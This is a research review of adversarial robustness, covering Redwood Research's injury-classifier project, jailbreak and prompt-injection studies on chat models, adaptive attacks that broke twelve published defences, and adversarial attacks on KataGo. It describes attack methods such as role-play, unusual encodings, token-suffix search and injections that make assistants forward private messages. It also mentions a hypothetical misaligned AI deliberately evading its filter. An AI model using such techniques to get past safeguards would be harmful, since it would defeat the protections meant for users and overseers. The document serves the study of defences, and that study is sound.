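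This result is compatible with Bubeck and colleagues' proof that a modest number of examples is enough, in principle, to find a robust classifier if one exists. The number required in their proof grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. Prach and Lampert allow every possible rule for the switches, which creates so many candidates that even the logarithm is in the millions. Photographs surely follow more regular rules, so Prach and Lampert's theorem describes a worst case and doesn't estimate how many photographs are needed in practice.

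### Too much computation, or too small a network

Bubeck and colleagues thought computation was the more likely obstacle. They constructed a task that a simple linear classifier can learn to do accurately. A modest number of examples contains enough information to find a robust classifier for the task, but any algorithm that learns only from averages over the data, as most training methods do, would need an exponential number of steps to find one. A follow-up, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), extended the result to all efficient algorithms under a standard assumption in cryptography. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) gave another task for which an efficient robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm can learn one.

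These tasks show that limited computation could be the obstacle to robustness. Proving this for photographs would require finding a similarly hidden structure in them, and human vision is again evidence against one. The forecast that adversarial examples "may be" an unavoidable by-product of limited computation was only tentative, and it remains unresolved.

A later argument concerned network size. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proved that a network needs about n × d parameters to fit n noisy training examples, each a list of d numbers, smoothly enough that small input changes cause only small output changes. Classically, about n parameters are enough to fit the examples without this smoothness. If a network with p parameters fits them, its steepest slope is at least on the order of √(nd/p).

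They then made what they called a "highly speculative" estimate for real images, which vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. They predicted that a robust network would need 1 to 10 million parameters for MNIST. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy had jumped at about 200,000 parameters and was still improving at 3 million. For ImageNet, the pair predicted at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the largest robustly trained networks had at most about a billion.

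The law assumes that the data are spread in a way similar to points on a sphere, and later work weakened its conclusion for other data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found that about n parameters may be enough for data in general. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites an extension of the law to the losses commonly used in classification. Bubeck and Sellke noted that the law doesn't apply if training stops before the network starts fitting the noise in its labels.

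On CIFAR-10, network size has not been the main constraint on robustness. Prach and Lampert trained networks that were robust on the training images but did poorly on new ones, and Bartoldson and colleagues beat a record with a network less than a third as large. The ImageNet prediction remains untested because the billion-parameter certified networks of 2026 are at least ten times too small. If it proved right, robustness would be possible but would require much larger networks.

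### Arguments about language models

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one. Training can make the ill-behaved component's weight very small. But a prompt containing text that the ill-behaved component would be more likely to produce increases that weight, because the text is evidence that this component is producing it.

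Wolf and colleagues treated a language model as a weighted mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one. They proved that if the ill-behaved component's initial weight is above zero, however small, some prompt can make it dominate. Suppose its weight starts at one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt is ten times more likely to come from it than from the well-behaved component. The two have equal weight after six sentences, and the ill-behaved component has 99% of the weight after eight. If further training makes the initial weight a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only three more sentences.

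The proof assumes that the ill-behaved component keeps misbehaving, and stays distinguishable from the other component, however long the prompt becomes. The group found some support for this in Meta's LLaMA models, which misbehaved when given prompts built by their method. But a model might learn to refuse whenever a conversation fills up with harmful text, and it would then have no component that meets the proof's assumption. The theorem also covers only the model itself, and a developer can add a filter that blocks the prompt or the answer.

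*LLM Censorship* (2023) argues that no filter can reliably judge outputs by their meaning, because a model that follows instructions can be told to disguise its answer. The problem can even be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. For example, if the output is a computer program, no general method can determine everything the program will do. An attacker can also assemble a forbidden answer from several permitted ones.

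Undecidability means that no filter can always be right, but a filter can still be cautious and reject every output it can't verify, much as conservative certification methods give no answer for images they can't prove safe. This makes the system less useful, and it doesn't stop an attacker who combines individually harmless answers. The paper recommends treating the matter as a security problem, where the aim is to control and reduce risk.

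*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses cryptography to reach a similar conclusion. It shows that, under standard assumptions, filtering prompts or responses can be computationally intractable for a filter outside the model. Roughly, a capable model may be able to decode a message that looks harmless to a weaker filter. The paper concludes that developers cannot leave judgement to an external filter. The argument is much weaker for a filter that is as capable as the model or can inspect its internal workings. The paper also does not establish how many real attackers could write such messages, or how often the model would answer them.

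### Perfect and adequate defences

Most of these theorems concern worst-case data or perfect defences, which would stop every attack that the threat model permits. None rules out an adequate defence for real images or real language models, meaning one that would stop enough attacks, or make them difficult enough, for a particular use.

The evidence so far supports, but can't prove, the claim that no perfect defence exists. The best CIFAR-10 network still fails on more than a quarter of attacked images, and no filter or training method is known to stop every jailbreak. The claim that no adequate defence exists is too broad, because adequacy depends on how many errors are acceptable. Certified accuracy of about 98% on MNIST against small perturbations is adequate for anyone who can accept a few errors in a hundred, but someone who can't accept a single failure needs a perfect defence.

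## Redwood Research's attempt to train out a rare failure

In August 2021 Redwood Research, a lab that works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), began a project that aimed for almost no failures. Its researchers wanted a language model that could continue any story without ever describing an injury. They planned to use adversarial training, with people as the attackers and no limit on how much of the text an attacker could change.

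### The target

The injury rule was an arbitrary stand-in for the requirement that future systems never commit even one catastrophic act. The researchers wanted a present-day task with the same structure. People without special training can recognise an injury in a story, and small models can do the task passably. But nobody can define "injury" formally, which ruled out the kind of proofs used for pixel changes.

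Redwood wanted a system so reliable that nobody could find a prompt with a noticeable chance of producing a description of an injury. It also wanted readers to prefer the safe system's continuations to the original model's about half the time, so that making the system safe would barely reduce quality. The researchers were unsure how literally to take "never", and spoke of wanting enough nines of reliability that they would have to invent something new. Paul Christiano, who proposed the project, had in mind ten to thirty nines, where ten nines means one failure in ten billion.

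### A generator and a filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the system that Redwood built. Its generator is GPT-Neo, a public language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which the team trained further on fan fiction. The generator takes three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. A separate classifier with 304 million parameters then estimates the probability that the new sentence introduces an injury. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and generates another, up to 100 times.

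To train the classifier, contractors labelled 166,210 snippets, each consisting of a prompt and a continuation, and about a tenth contained injuries. A continuation counted as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an existing one was worse than the prompt implied. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted too. The rule was hard to apply to fan fiction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, an outside account of the project, the guidance on edge cases ran to eight pages and counted injuries to vampires but not to skeletons.

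A lower threshold makes the system safer but discards more good sentences. The team asked contractors to compare pairs of unfiltered continuations and used their choices to calculate output quality at any threshold. They then chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for readers' preference for the filtered text stayed above 48%, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The resulting thresholds were about 0.2%, and the system rejected any sentence to which the classifier gave a higher chance of injury. This discarded 50–60% of the generator's sentences, but readers still preferred the filtered text between 49.2% and 49.6% of the time.

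Cautious filtering did little harm to average quality, partly because a story can continue in many harmless ways. Also, only 2.4% of unfiltered continuations contained an injury, so hard cases such as fight scenes hardly affected the average. Astral Codex Ten shows a prompt about a nuclear bomb for which the only acceptable continuation was an author's note about writing fan fiction for the first time. Ziegler and colleagues did not expect every important task to allow such caution with so little loss of quality.

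### Three rounds of attacks

In the first round, contractors wrote snippets by hand and watched the classifier's score as they typed. They could submit a snippet if they thought it described an injury and its score was below 5%. This produced 1,492 training examples, and other contractors judged that 46% of them described an injury. In the second round, the team used GPT-3, a much larger language model, to paraphrase these snippets, and kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier accepted as safe.

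For the third round, the team built a rewriting tool. Contractors started from a snippet with an obvious injury, and the tool highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score. Clicking a word showed plausible replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score. Contractors wrote another 4,904 training examples this way.

The team trained a new classifier after each round and also updated it once partway through each round of human attacks. For the final comparison, each adversarial snippet replaced an ordinary one, so all the classifiers trained on the same number of snippets and any difference between them had to come from the kind of data.

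Contractors could write both the prompt and the continuation, even if the generator would almost never have produced that continuation. This gave them more freedom than the original target, under which attackers could choose only the prompt. The team allowed this because restricting contractors would have slowed the work, and because it expected that a future misaligned AI system might deliberately try to get past its filter.

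### What adversarial training changed

The team tested the classifiers on 100,033 new snippets, 2,447 of them injurious, and timed contractors as they looked for failures.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious test snippets missed | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Estimated rate of injuries after filtering | 0.0030% | 0.0022% |
| 95% interval for that rate | 0 to 0.0070% | 0 to 0.0056% |
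| Harmless test snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Minutes to find a failure with the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Minutes to find a failure without the tool | 20 | 44 |

Estimating the failure rate after filtering requires weighting the accepted continuations, because the system generates continuations until the classifier accepts one. Even prompts whose continuations are usually rejected therefore produce output. Suppose the classifier accepts only one continuation in 20 for a violent prompt. A test with one continuation per prompt will rarely include an accepted one from that prompt, but the real system will nearly always produce one. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by giving each accepted continuation from such a prompt a larger weight, 20 in this example. They warned that the true uncertainty was probably larger than their intervals indicated, because a single undetected failure with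 a heavy weight would raise the estimate substantially.

Filtering alone reduced the rate of injuries about 800-fold, from 2.4% to 0.003%. Adversarial training then made no measurable difference on ordinary inputs, but attackers needed about twice as long to find each failure. For contractors without the tool, Ziegler and colleagues estimated that it took 2.2 times as long, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.5. The final classifier caught most of the attacks written against earlier versions, and attacks that fooled it usually fooled the earlier versions too. Adversarial training had therefore removed some weaknesses without adding many new ones.

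The final classifier's two misses on ordinary inputs were mild. One said that a character "didn't look so good" the last time someone saw him, and the other referred to a past life, which implies a past death. Contractors' attacks on the final classifier were also mostly borderline. In a sample of ten, the worst only implied that a character's father had died, whereas the worst against the original classifier was about a man who had lost a hand.

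Redwood's own researchers found much more blatant failures. One researcher used the rewriting tool for about 40 minutes to produce a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier assigned it a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough to pass. Astral Codex Ten describes several similar passages, which surround a moment of extreme violence with a gentle romantic scene and text resembling spam.

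### Why a rare failure was easy to find

A failure rate of about one in 33,000 on ordinary inputs gave little protection against attackers, who deliberately search for failures. Redwood estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier by random sampling would require labelling about 30,000 snippets and cost about $10,000. A contractor using the tool could find one in 13 minutes, for about $8.

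The tool made the search more efficient than picking sentences at random because it showed which changes lowered the classifier's score. If each new word halved that score, a sentence that started at 68% would drop below 0.2% after nine changes.

Many of the inputs that attackers find also barely affect the ordinary failure rate. The generator almost never writes a love scene that turns into exploding eyes and then spam, so the measured rate would be about the same whether the classifier caught every such passage or none. More random testing would estimate the ordinary rate more precisely but would reveal little about these passages.

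The ordinary failure rate of 0.0022% was also not close to "never". At that rate, a service that wrote a million continuations a day would produce about 22 a day that described an injury.

### Redwood's correction

Redwood first presented these results as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the risk of an AI system that hides its aims. The abstract of the paper's first version emphasised the filter's reduction from 2.4% to 0.003%. That version also reported that the rewriting tool made attackers ten times as productive, based on an informal trial with one contractor. When the team measured this properly, the tool made contractors only about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. The final abstract replaced the 0.003% figure with the attackers' times.

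Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, published a fuller correction in September 2022, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, under the username dmz. He wrote that the team "fell well short" of its target. Adversarial training had not reduced the random failure rate or eliminated highly egregious failures. He called the tone of the original announcement "too positive" and said the team regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had achieved.

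The project missed its target even without attackers, because random sampling still found text describing injuries. Its reliability on ordinary inputs was between 99.99% and 99.999%. The researchers had presented the target as an ambition and never predicted they would reach it, so missing it counts only mildly against their judgement.

dmz thought the team should have trained on worse failures. It had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, and the easiest way to do that was to write injuries that barely counted. Rewarding blatant injuries would have given the classifier more useful examples.

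He also thought the team should have retrained the classifier far more often. The team updated it only once while contractors were using the rewriting tool, so contractors could keep repeating tactics that worked. Frequent updates would have forced them to find new ones. He suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of these particular attacks. If so, the doubling of attackers' time overstates how much more robust the classifier became.

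### Whether the task or the model was too weak

The project gives only limited evidence about adversarial training in general, because the classifier learned so little from the attacks. In a quick follow-up analysis, the team had the classifier label a snippet injurious only if it put the probability of injury above 50%. It labelled more than 99% of held-out snippets from the rewriting tool as harmless, although about two-thirds of them described injuries. dmz attributed this to the model's small size and the small number of adversarial examples, about 6,000. He did not think the project showed that adversarial training fails, since the team's own choices could explain the result.

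Some failures occurred because the model did not understand the story. Astral Codex Ten describes one in which a character must press a button before a timer runs out, or a crate will crush her legs. The continuation says that the timer ran out, and the model did not infer the injury. In their 2021 plan, the researchers had excused such failures if the generator also misunderstood the passage, because they were more concerned about systems that knowingly cause harm.

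dmz therefore proposed changing the task so that only a capable model could fail. The rule would cover only vividly described injuries, and the model under test would be the one writing the story. A weak model would then almost never break the rule, and a model able to write such descriptions should also be able to learn to avoid them. Without a change like this, a larger model might score better merely because it understood more of the stories, and that would reveal little about alignment. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do much better, but thought the basic problem would remain because even the best models of the time misunderstood things that people understand.

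Quintin Pope, commenting on the correction, tested GPT-3 on the exploding-eyes passage. The model missed the injury when he asked directly but found it when he told it to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, replied that this was unsurprising because the attacker had designed the passage to fool a different model. He said the important question was how easily someone could find failures by attacking GPT-3 itself. Thomas was right that surviving an attack built for another model is weak evidence of robustness, as the broken image defences showed. But Pope pointed out that the passage had also fooled GPT-3 until it reasoned step by step, so his test suggested that reasoning helped.

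Thomas also defended the classifier by comparing it with earlier models trained on examples that people had written to fool them. When he tried a sentiment-analysis model from Meta's Dynabench project, it seemed to him substantially less robust than Redwood's classifier. This is weak evidence that Redwood's method was better, because it was only an impression and the two models did different tasks.

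Pope wanted to see how hard it would be to attack a GPT-3 classifier that reasoned before answering. Redwood's rewriting tool traced a single score back to individual words. A model that writes out its reasoning first doesn't provide such a score as directly, so the tool would have needed changes. dmz said the team would instead move to simpler tasks that a computer could check, where it expected to learn faster than with human contractors.

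## Safety-trained chat models and their defences against jailbreaks

While Redwood was testing its injury filter, larger AI companies were red teaming their own chat models, which means attacking them to find failures before the public had access. They used these failures to train the models to refuse harmful requests. Their publications from 2022 and 2023 include both cautious and confident statements about how well this would work.

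### What developers expected

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, automated the search for failures. The team had one language model write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and used a classifier to spot offensive replies. Of half a million questions, 3.7% drew an offensive reply. When the team rewarded the questioning model for provoking such replies, its success rate rose above 40%, but it mostly relied on one trick, with 78% of its questions containing the word "invisible".

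Perez and colleagues predicted that fixing such failures before release would make the deployed model "much harder to exploit". They also thought that training the questioner and the chatbot against each other "may greatly increase the robustness" of the chatbot. But they cautioned that an attacker needs only one success and that their method would not find every failure. Their experiments did not test either prediction, because they had not yet trained the chatbot to avoid the failures they found.

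*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used human choices to train a chat model. Crowdworkers talked to a model and chose between two possible replies at each turn. Workers seeking help chose the more helpful reply, while those trying to provoke harm chose the more harmful one. A second network, the preference model, learned from these choices to score replies. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the chat model to produce replies that score highly, a method known as RLHF.

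Bai and colleagues were "optimistic that at present capability levels" their techniques were a reasonable way to make models helpful and harmless. But they also said they had "essentially focused on the average-case behavior" and had not studied the worst case, and they worried that the training might align models only "on the surface". Their optimism was therefore not a forecast about jailbreaks, although a reader could easily have taken it for one.

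Five months later, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues published 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers on Anthropic's models in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). They called RLHF "our most promising safety intervention". Larger RLHF models were harder to attack according to the preference model's scores, but the attackers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size. They acknowledged that their models still produced many harmful replies. Anthropic staff had also found that asking a model to play a malevolent character was an effective attack, but the published data contained no attacks of this kind.

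Companies hedged less when they announced products. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. Anthropic described Claude v1.3 as "safer and less susceptible to adversarial attacks". Both statements compare a model with a weaker predecessor. *Constitutional AI* (2022) similarly described a model trained for harmlessness as "significantly more harmless" than one trained only to be helpful. All three claims could be true of a model that a persistent attacker could defeat every time.

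### Two reasons refusal training fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 against jailbreaks and proposed two explanations for why such attacks succeed. The first is "competing objectives". A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set these goals against one another. For example, the attacker can add harmless-looking instructions about how to phrase the answer. The model has learned to follow such instructions, and once it has begun an answer in the requested style, it is unlikely to continue with a refusal.

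The second explanation is mismatched generalization. A model learns its abilities from an enormous and varied body of text, but it learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It can therefore understand some requests, such as those in an unusual encoding, that look nothing like the ones it learned to refuse.

Wei and colleagues tried 30 attack methods on 32 harmful requests, which they took or adapted from the developers' red teaming. The table shows the share of requests that each model answered.

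| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% |
| A popular role-play prompt from a jailbreak-sharing website | 75% | 0% |
| An unusual text encoding | 34% | 38% |
| The most successful combination of simple attacks | 94% | 84% |
| Any of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

The group then ran its three best attacks on 317 requests it had not seen while designing them. At least one of the three worked on 96% of the requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. Any on-topic answer counted as a success, whatever its quality, so these figures measure how often the models failed to refuse, not how much harm resulted.

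Claude's results also show the limits of training against known attacks. Claude resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and it even refused a harmless request framed the same way. This training did not protect it against the other attacks.

Some of the experiments tested the explanations directly. When Wei and colleagues kept an attack's form but replaced its phrasing instructions with neutral or opposite ones, its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6% in one case and from 25% to 0% in another. Encoded requests failed against the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo because it couldn't decode them, while GPT-4 could decode them but had not learned to refuse them reliably. As the group acknowledged, this evidence is indirect because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data and methods private.

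Wei and colleagues argued that larger models alone would not solve either problem, and that a safeguard must be about as sophisticated as the model it protects. For example, a simple filter that can't read an encoding can't block a request written in it. They also expected people to use language models to write attacks on language models, which has since become common. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses the same two explanations. It hypothesizes that a model may resist several attacks separately but fail when an attacker combines them, as GPT-4 did in 2023.

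### Automated search

Other researchers in 2023 wrote programs to find jailbreaks. The best-known program, by Zou and colleagues, adds a short string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps changing the string until the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The strings are usually gibberish, so training on ordinary harmful requests does little to prepare a model for them.

This search is much harder than searching for adversarial images, because PGD relies on small steps and there is no small step from one word to another. Zou and colleagues' program therefore has to try many replacements. To produce a string of 20 tokens, it typically runs for 500 steps and queries the model 512 times at each step, or 256,000 times in all. That same year, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues asked in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* whether safety training also gives robustness. Rando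 and colleagues cite that paper when discussing how hard it is to search for attacks on language models.

A well-designed program nearly always finds better attacks on image classifiers than a person can, but skilled people often find jailbreaks for chat models that programs miss. A failed automated attack is therefore only weak evidence that a chat model is safe, yet designers of new defences have often relied on such evidence.

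### Training against attacks

The most direct fix is to collect successful jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them, much as Redwood did with its injury classifier. This teaches the model about attacks that people have already found. Generating new attacks throughout training, as Mądry and colleagues did for images, would take an enormous amount of computation for a chat model if each attack took 256,000 queries.

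Latent adversarial training avoids the slow search for jailbreak prompts by altering the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Activations can change by small amounts, so gradients can find the most damaging change quickly. The training objective resembles Mądry and colleagues', except that the attacker alters activations instead of pixels. Casper and colleagues stated the hope in the title of a 2024 paper, *Defending against unforeseen failure modes with latent adversarial training*. If training covers harmful internal changes, the developer may not need to predict which prompts will cause them.

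The limit on the changes to activations is hard to choose because nobody knows which changes a real prompt can produce. The training may therefore cover many changes that never occur and miss some that do, so a low loss under this attack doesn't show that the model will resist real jailbreak prompts.

Circuit breakers, which a team led by Andy Zou proposed in 2024, also work on internal states. Training makes the model divert its activations when they begin to resemble those that lead to harmful output, and the answer becomes incoherent. A defence that detected those states would not need to detect harmful prompts, which is an advantage because there may be countless ways to ask for bomb-making instructions but far fewer internal states from which a model can write them.

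Rando and colleagues were sceptical of this approach because similar detectors for adversarial images had failed. They cited work from 2024 showing that methods based on internal states do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in language models either. The strongest published result against circuit breakers came a year later.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breakers and eleven other defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and published the study in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference. The study covered prompt injection as well as jailbreaks. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that a model reads while working for somebody else. A successful injection might make an AI assistant forward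 its user's private messages.

The team used four families of attack:

- Gradient attacks estimate which changes to the text would help and convert them back into tokens. The team found these unreliable.
- In reinforcement learning attacks, one language model proposes prompts, receives a score for each and is trained to propose better ones.
- Search attacks keep a pool of promising prompts and ask a language model to vary the best of them.
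- Human attackers competed online, with more than 500 people taking part.

The team chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work against each defence. The table lists the best automated result reported for each.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Threat | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Injection | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Injection | over 95% |
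| RPO | Adds a safety prompt optimised against known attacks | Jailbreak | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Disrupts harmful internal states | Jailbreak | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on sample injections | Injection | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on sample injections | Injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Flag suspicious text with a classifier | Injection | over 90% each |
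| PIGuard | Flags suspicious text with a classifier | Injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a second model from a secret task | Injection | every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | Injection | 95% |

The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. MetaSecAlign's, for example, was 2% on a fixed set of injections. On the same kind of fixed test, Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, then raised them above 95% by searching for new attacks. The fixed tests measured resistance to old attacks, some of which designers had used to build the defences.

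MELON is easier to defeat when the attacker knows how it works. It runs the model twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the model takes the same actions again, something in the outside text must be causing them. An attack without knowledge of this procedure succeeded 76% of the time. Given a full description, the attacker found injections that took effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

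People did even better than the programs. On a subset of the tests, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time, despite having limited information about the systems. Hundreds of people were trying and one success was enough, so the human figure is not much of a guide to what one typical attacker could do, though it is a fair measure of the risk when attackers can share what they find.

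The results show that most of the designers' implicit forecasts were wrong, because the attacks raised success rates from near zero to almost 100%. They show less about how much protection the defences give in practice. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker a lot of computing power and did not measure how much effort each break required. They also gave their search attack the detectors' confidence scores, which an outsider may not be able to see. They accepted that detectors can stop unsophisticated attackers, but argued that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary AI chips should not count as secure.

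The study also contains more evidence about prompt injection than about jailbreaks, since only RPO and Circuit Breakers were defences against jailbreaks. Its success rates come from different tests, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't mean it is the best of the twelve. The classifiers were mostly small models, so the results don't apply directly to the larger classifiers that AI companies now use to guard their chat products.

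Nasr and colleagues concluded, as image researchers had, that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalise to new ones. They thought language-model defences were tested less well than image defences had been a decade earlier. Their results with human attackers suggest that better automated tests would not be enough, because a defence that withstood all of them might still fail against people.

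### One attempt or fifteen

The 2025 study mostly tested defences added to existing models. A 2026 benchmark in *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, tested how well leading models themselves resisted attacks when they worked as agents and read outside content. In each of 21 scenarios, an attacking language model could adjust its approach in response to the defending model's replies, for up to 15 rounds.

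The attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time on their first attempt and 8.3–19.0% of the time over all 15 rounds, so a single-attempt test would have made every model look nearly secure. Repetition alone may explain some of the increase, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once in about 14% of cases. The cause of the increase hardly matters to a defender, because real attackers can also try again.

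Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar average failure rates across all scenarios, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attackers defeated Opus 60% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 7%. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct attacks as the best one found alone, so a test with a single attacker could have missed more than half.

These rates are far below those in the 2025 study, which might mean that leading models have become harder to attack. The two studies are too different to establish this, because 15 rounds give an attacker far fewer attempts than a long automated search or a competition among hundreds of people. But the benchmark favoured the attacker in one respect, because the defending model treated each round as a new conversation and could not detect repeated probing. A company that monitors accounts might detect it.

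### Whether the field is making progress

Rando and colleagues think results like these reflect a problem with the whole field. They titled their 2025 paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, then renamed it *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The new title is much stronger than the text, where they warn that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress".

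They argue that jailbreaks are also harder to solve because harm has no formal definition and the attacker has no natural limits, so a designer can't optimise for a goal that nobody can write down. They see little hope of building defences for language models on firm principles.

Defences for chat models are also harder to evaluate. When a language model judges whether an attack succeeded, the attack may fool the judge as well as the defence. A defence whose filter resembles the judge can also get a nearly perfect score, because it blocks the answers the judge would count as harmful and misses those the judge would miss. A model that refuses everything is perfectly safe, so testers must also measure usefulness, but no test can cover all of a chat model's uses. Companies also change their models without announcing it, which can make earlier experiments impossible to repeat.

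Rando and colleagues consider several opposing views, including that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from artificial ones, such as pixel limits, to attacks that people actually attempt. They agree that demonstrating real vulnerabilities is worthwhile, but recommend narrow, precisely defined problems for making scientific progress. They argue that a field that can't solve those has little hope of solving broader ones. Earlier work on images gives them some support, since the pixel limit at least allowed researchers to measure progress.

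Another view is that no single defence has to be perfect, because a company can combine several and make failure rare. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems have protected users. But they worry that complicated and secret systems are difficult for outsiders to test, so a company may believe its system is secure only because nobody has been able to examine it properly.

The most direct challenge to the new title is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues concede that this "might hold generally true" but say that it mainly describes average cases, and that most models still produce harmful output under attack. The distinction is sound, but "not making any progress" doesn't account for defences that make attacks slower or more expensive without stopping them. Two of the paper's four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, also worked on the 2025 study of twelve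 defences and on many of the earlier attacks on image defences, so much of the evidence for the pessimistic view comes from one small group of researchers. Their shared outlook might influence which defences they attack and how they interpret the results, but it can't explain why the attacks worked.

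## Superhuman Go programs and the expectation that skill brings robustness

Redwood's classifier misread stories that people understand, and the chat models of 2023 made many ordinary mistakes, so attackers might have been exploiting incompetence. If so, a system far better than any person at its task should not make blunders that a weak opponent can exploit. Researchers could test this with Go programs, which had been beating the best human players since 2016.

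Few researchers seem to have stated the expectation as a forecast before 2022, but several arguments implied it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) discusses two of them. In self-play, a program learns by playing against itself, and idealised versions of this process provably approach a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Czarnecki and colleagues also argued in 2020 that games such as Go become more transitive as players improve, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. An opponent that loses to beginners should then be unable to beat a champion.

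Earlier attacks had not settled whether skill brings robustness. In 2020 Gleave and colleagues trained opponents that defeated simulated humanoid robots, but the robots performed below human level, so they could have lost because they lacked skill.

### Why Go is a clean test

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The rules determine the winner, so nobody has to judge whether an attack succeeded, as they do when deciding whether an altered picture still shows a cat or whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. An attacker can only make legal moves. A program trained by self-play has also faced an opponent trying to beat it in every training game.

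Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search then explores how the game might continue, adding one position to a tree of possibilities at each "visit". Users can set the number of visits per move, so researchers can measure how much extra computation helps. The team estimated that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and at a superhuman level beyond 128 visits. At 512 visits, its estimated rating is over 600 points above the top human's, so it should win about 97% of games against that player.

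Perfect play is far beyond any computer, so KataGo had to have some weakness. In principle, anyone could also beat it by training a stronger program for longer. The team therefore looked for an attacker that beat KataGo, took little compute to train, and lost to players KataGo would easily beat, because such an attacker must be exploiting a specific flaw.

### Training the attacker

The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position, but could not read its parameters or compute gradients through it. The attacking network started from random values and trained by playing repeatedly against KataGo, which stayed fixed, learning only from its own moves. An ordinary Go program uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies during search, but the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's.

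A random network loses every game against a champion, so it has little to learn from. The team started with an early, weak version of KataGo and switched to a stronger one whenever the attacker was winning often enough. Once the attacker could beat the latest version, they raised KataGo's search in stages to 131,072 visits.

### The dispute over scoring

The first successful attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after using 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. It secured one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. KataGo then passed, as players do when no useful moves remain, and the attacker ended the game by passing too. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard ruleset for computer Go, KataGo got no points for areas that still contained the attacker's stones. KataGo's network had estimated an average lead of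 about 134 points, but KataGo lost by about 86.

Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them before counting, and KataGo would have won. On the web forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the attack in *Adversarial policies beat professional-level Go AIs* relied on "abusing those technicalities". The commenter thought KataGo was built for the rules people use, but later added that the situation was less clear than it had first seemed. Tony Wang, the paper's first author, replied that KataGo had trained under the same rules, and that with little search it did not look far enough ahead to avoid the losing pass. The team had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass in a more human way.

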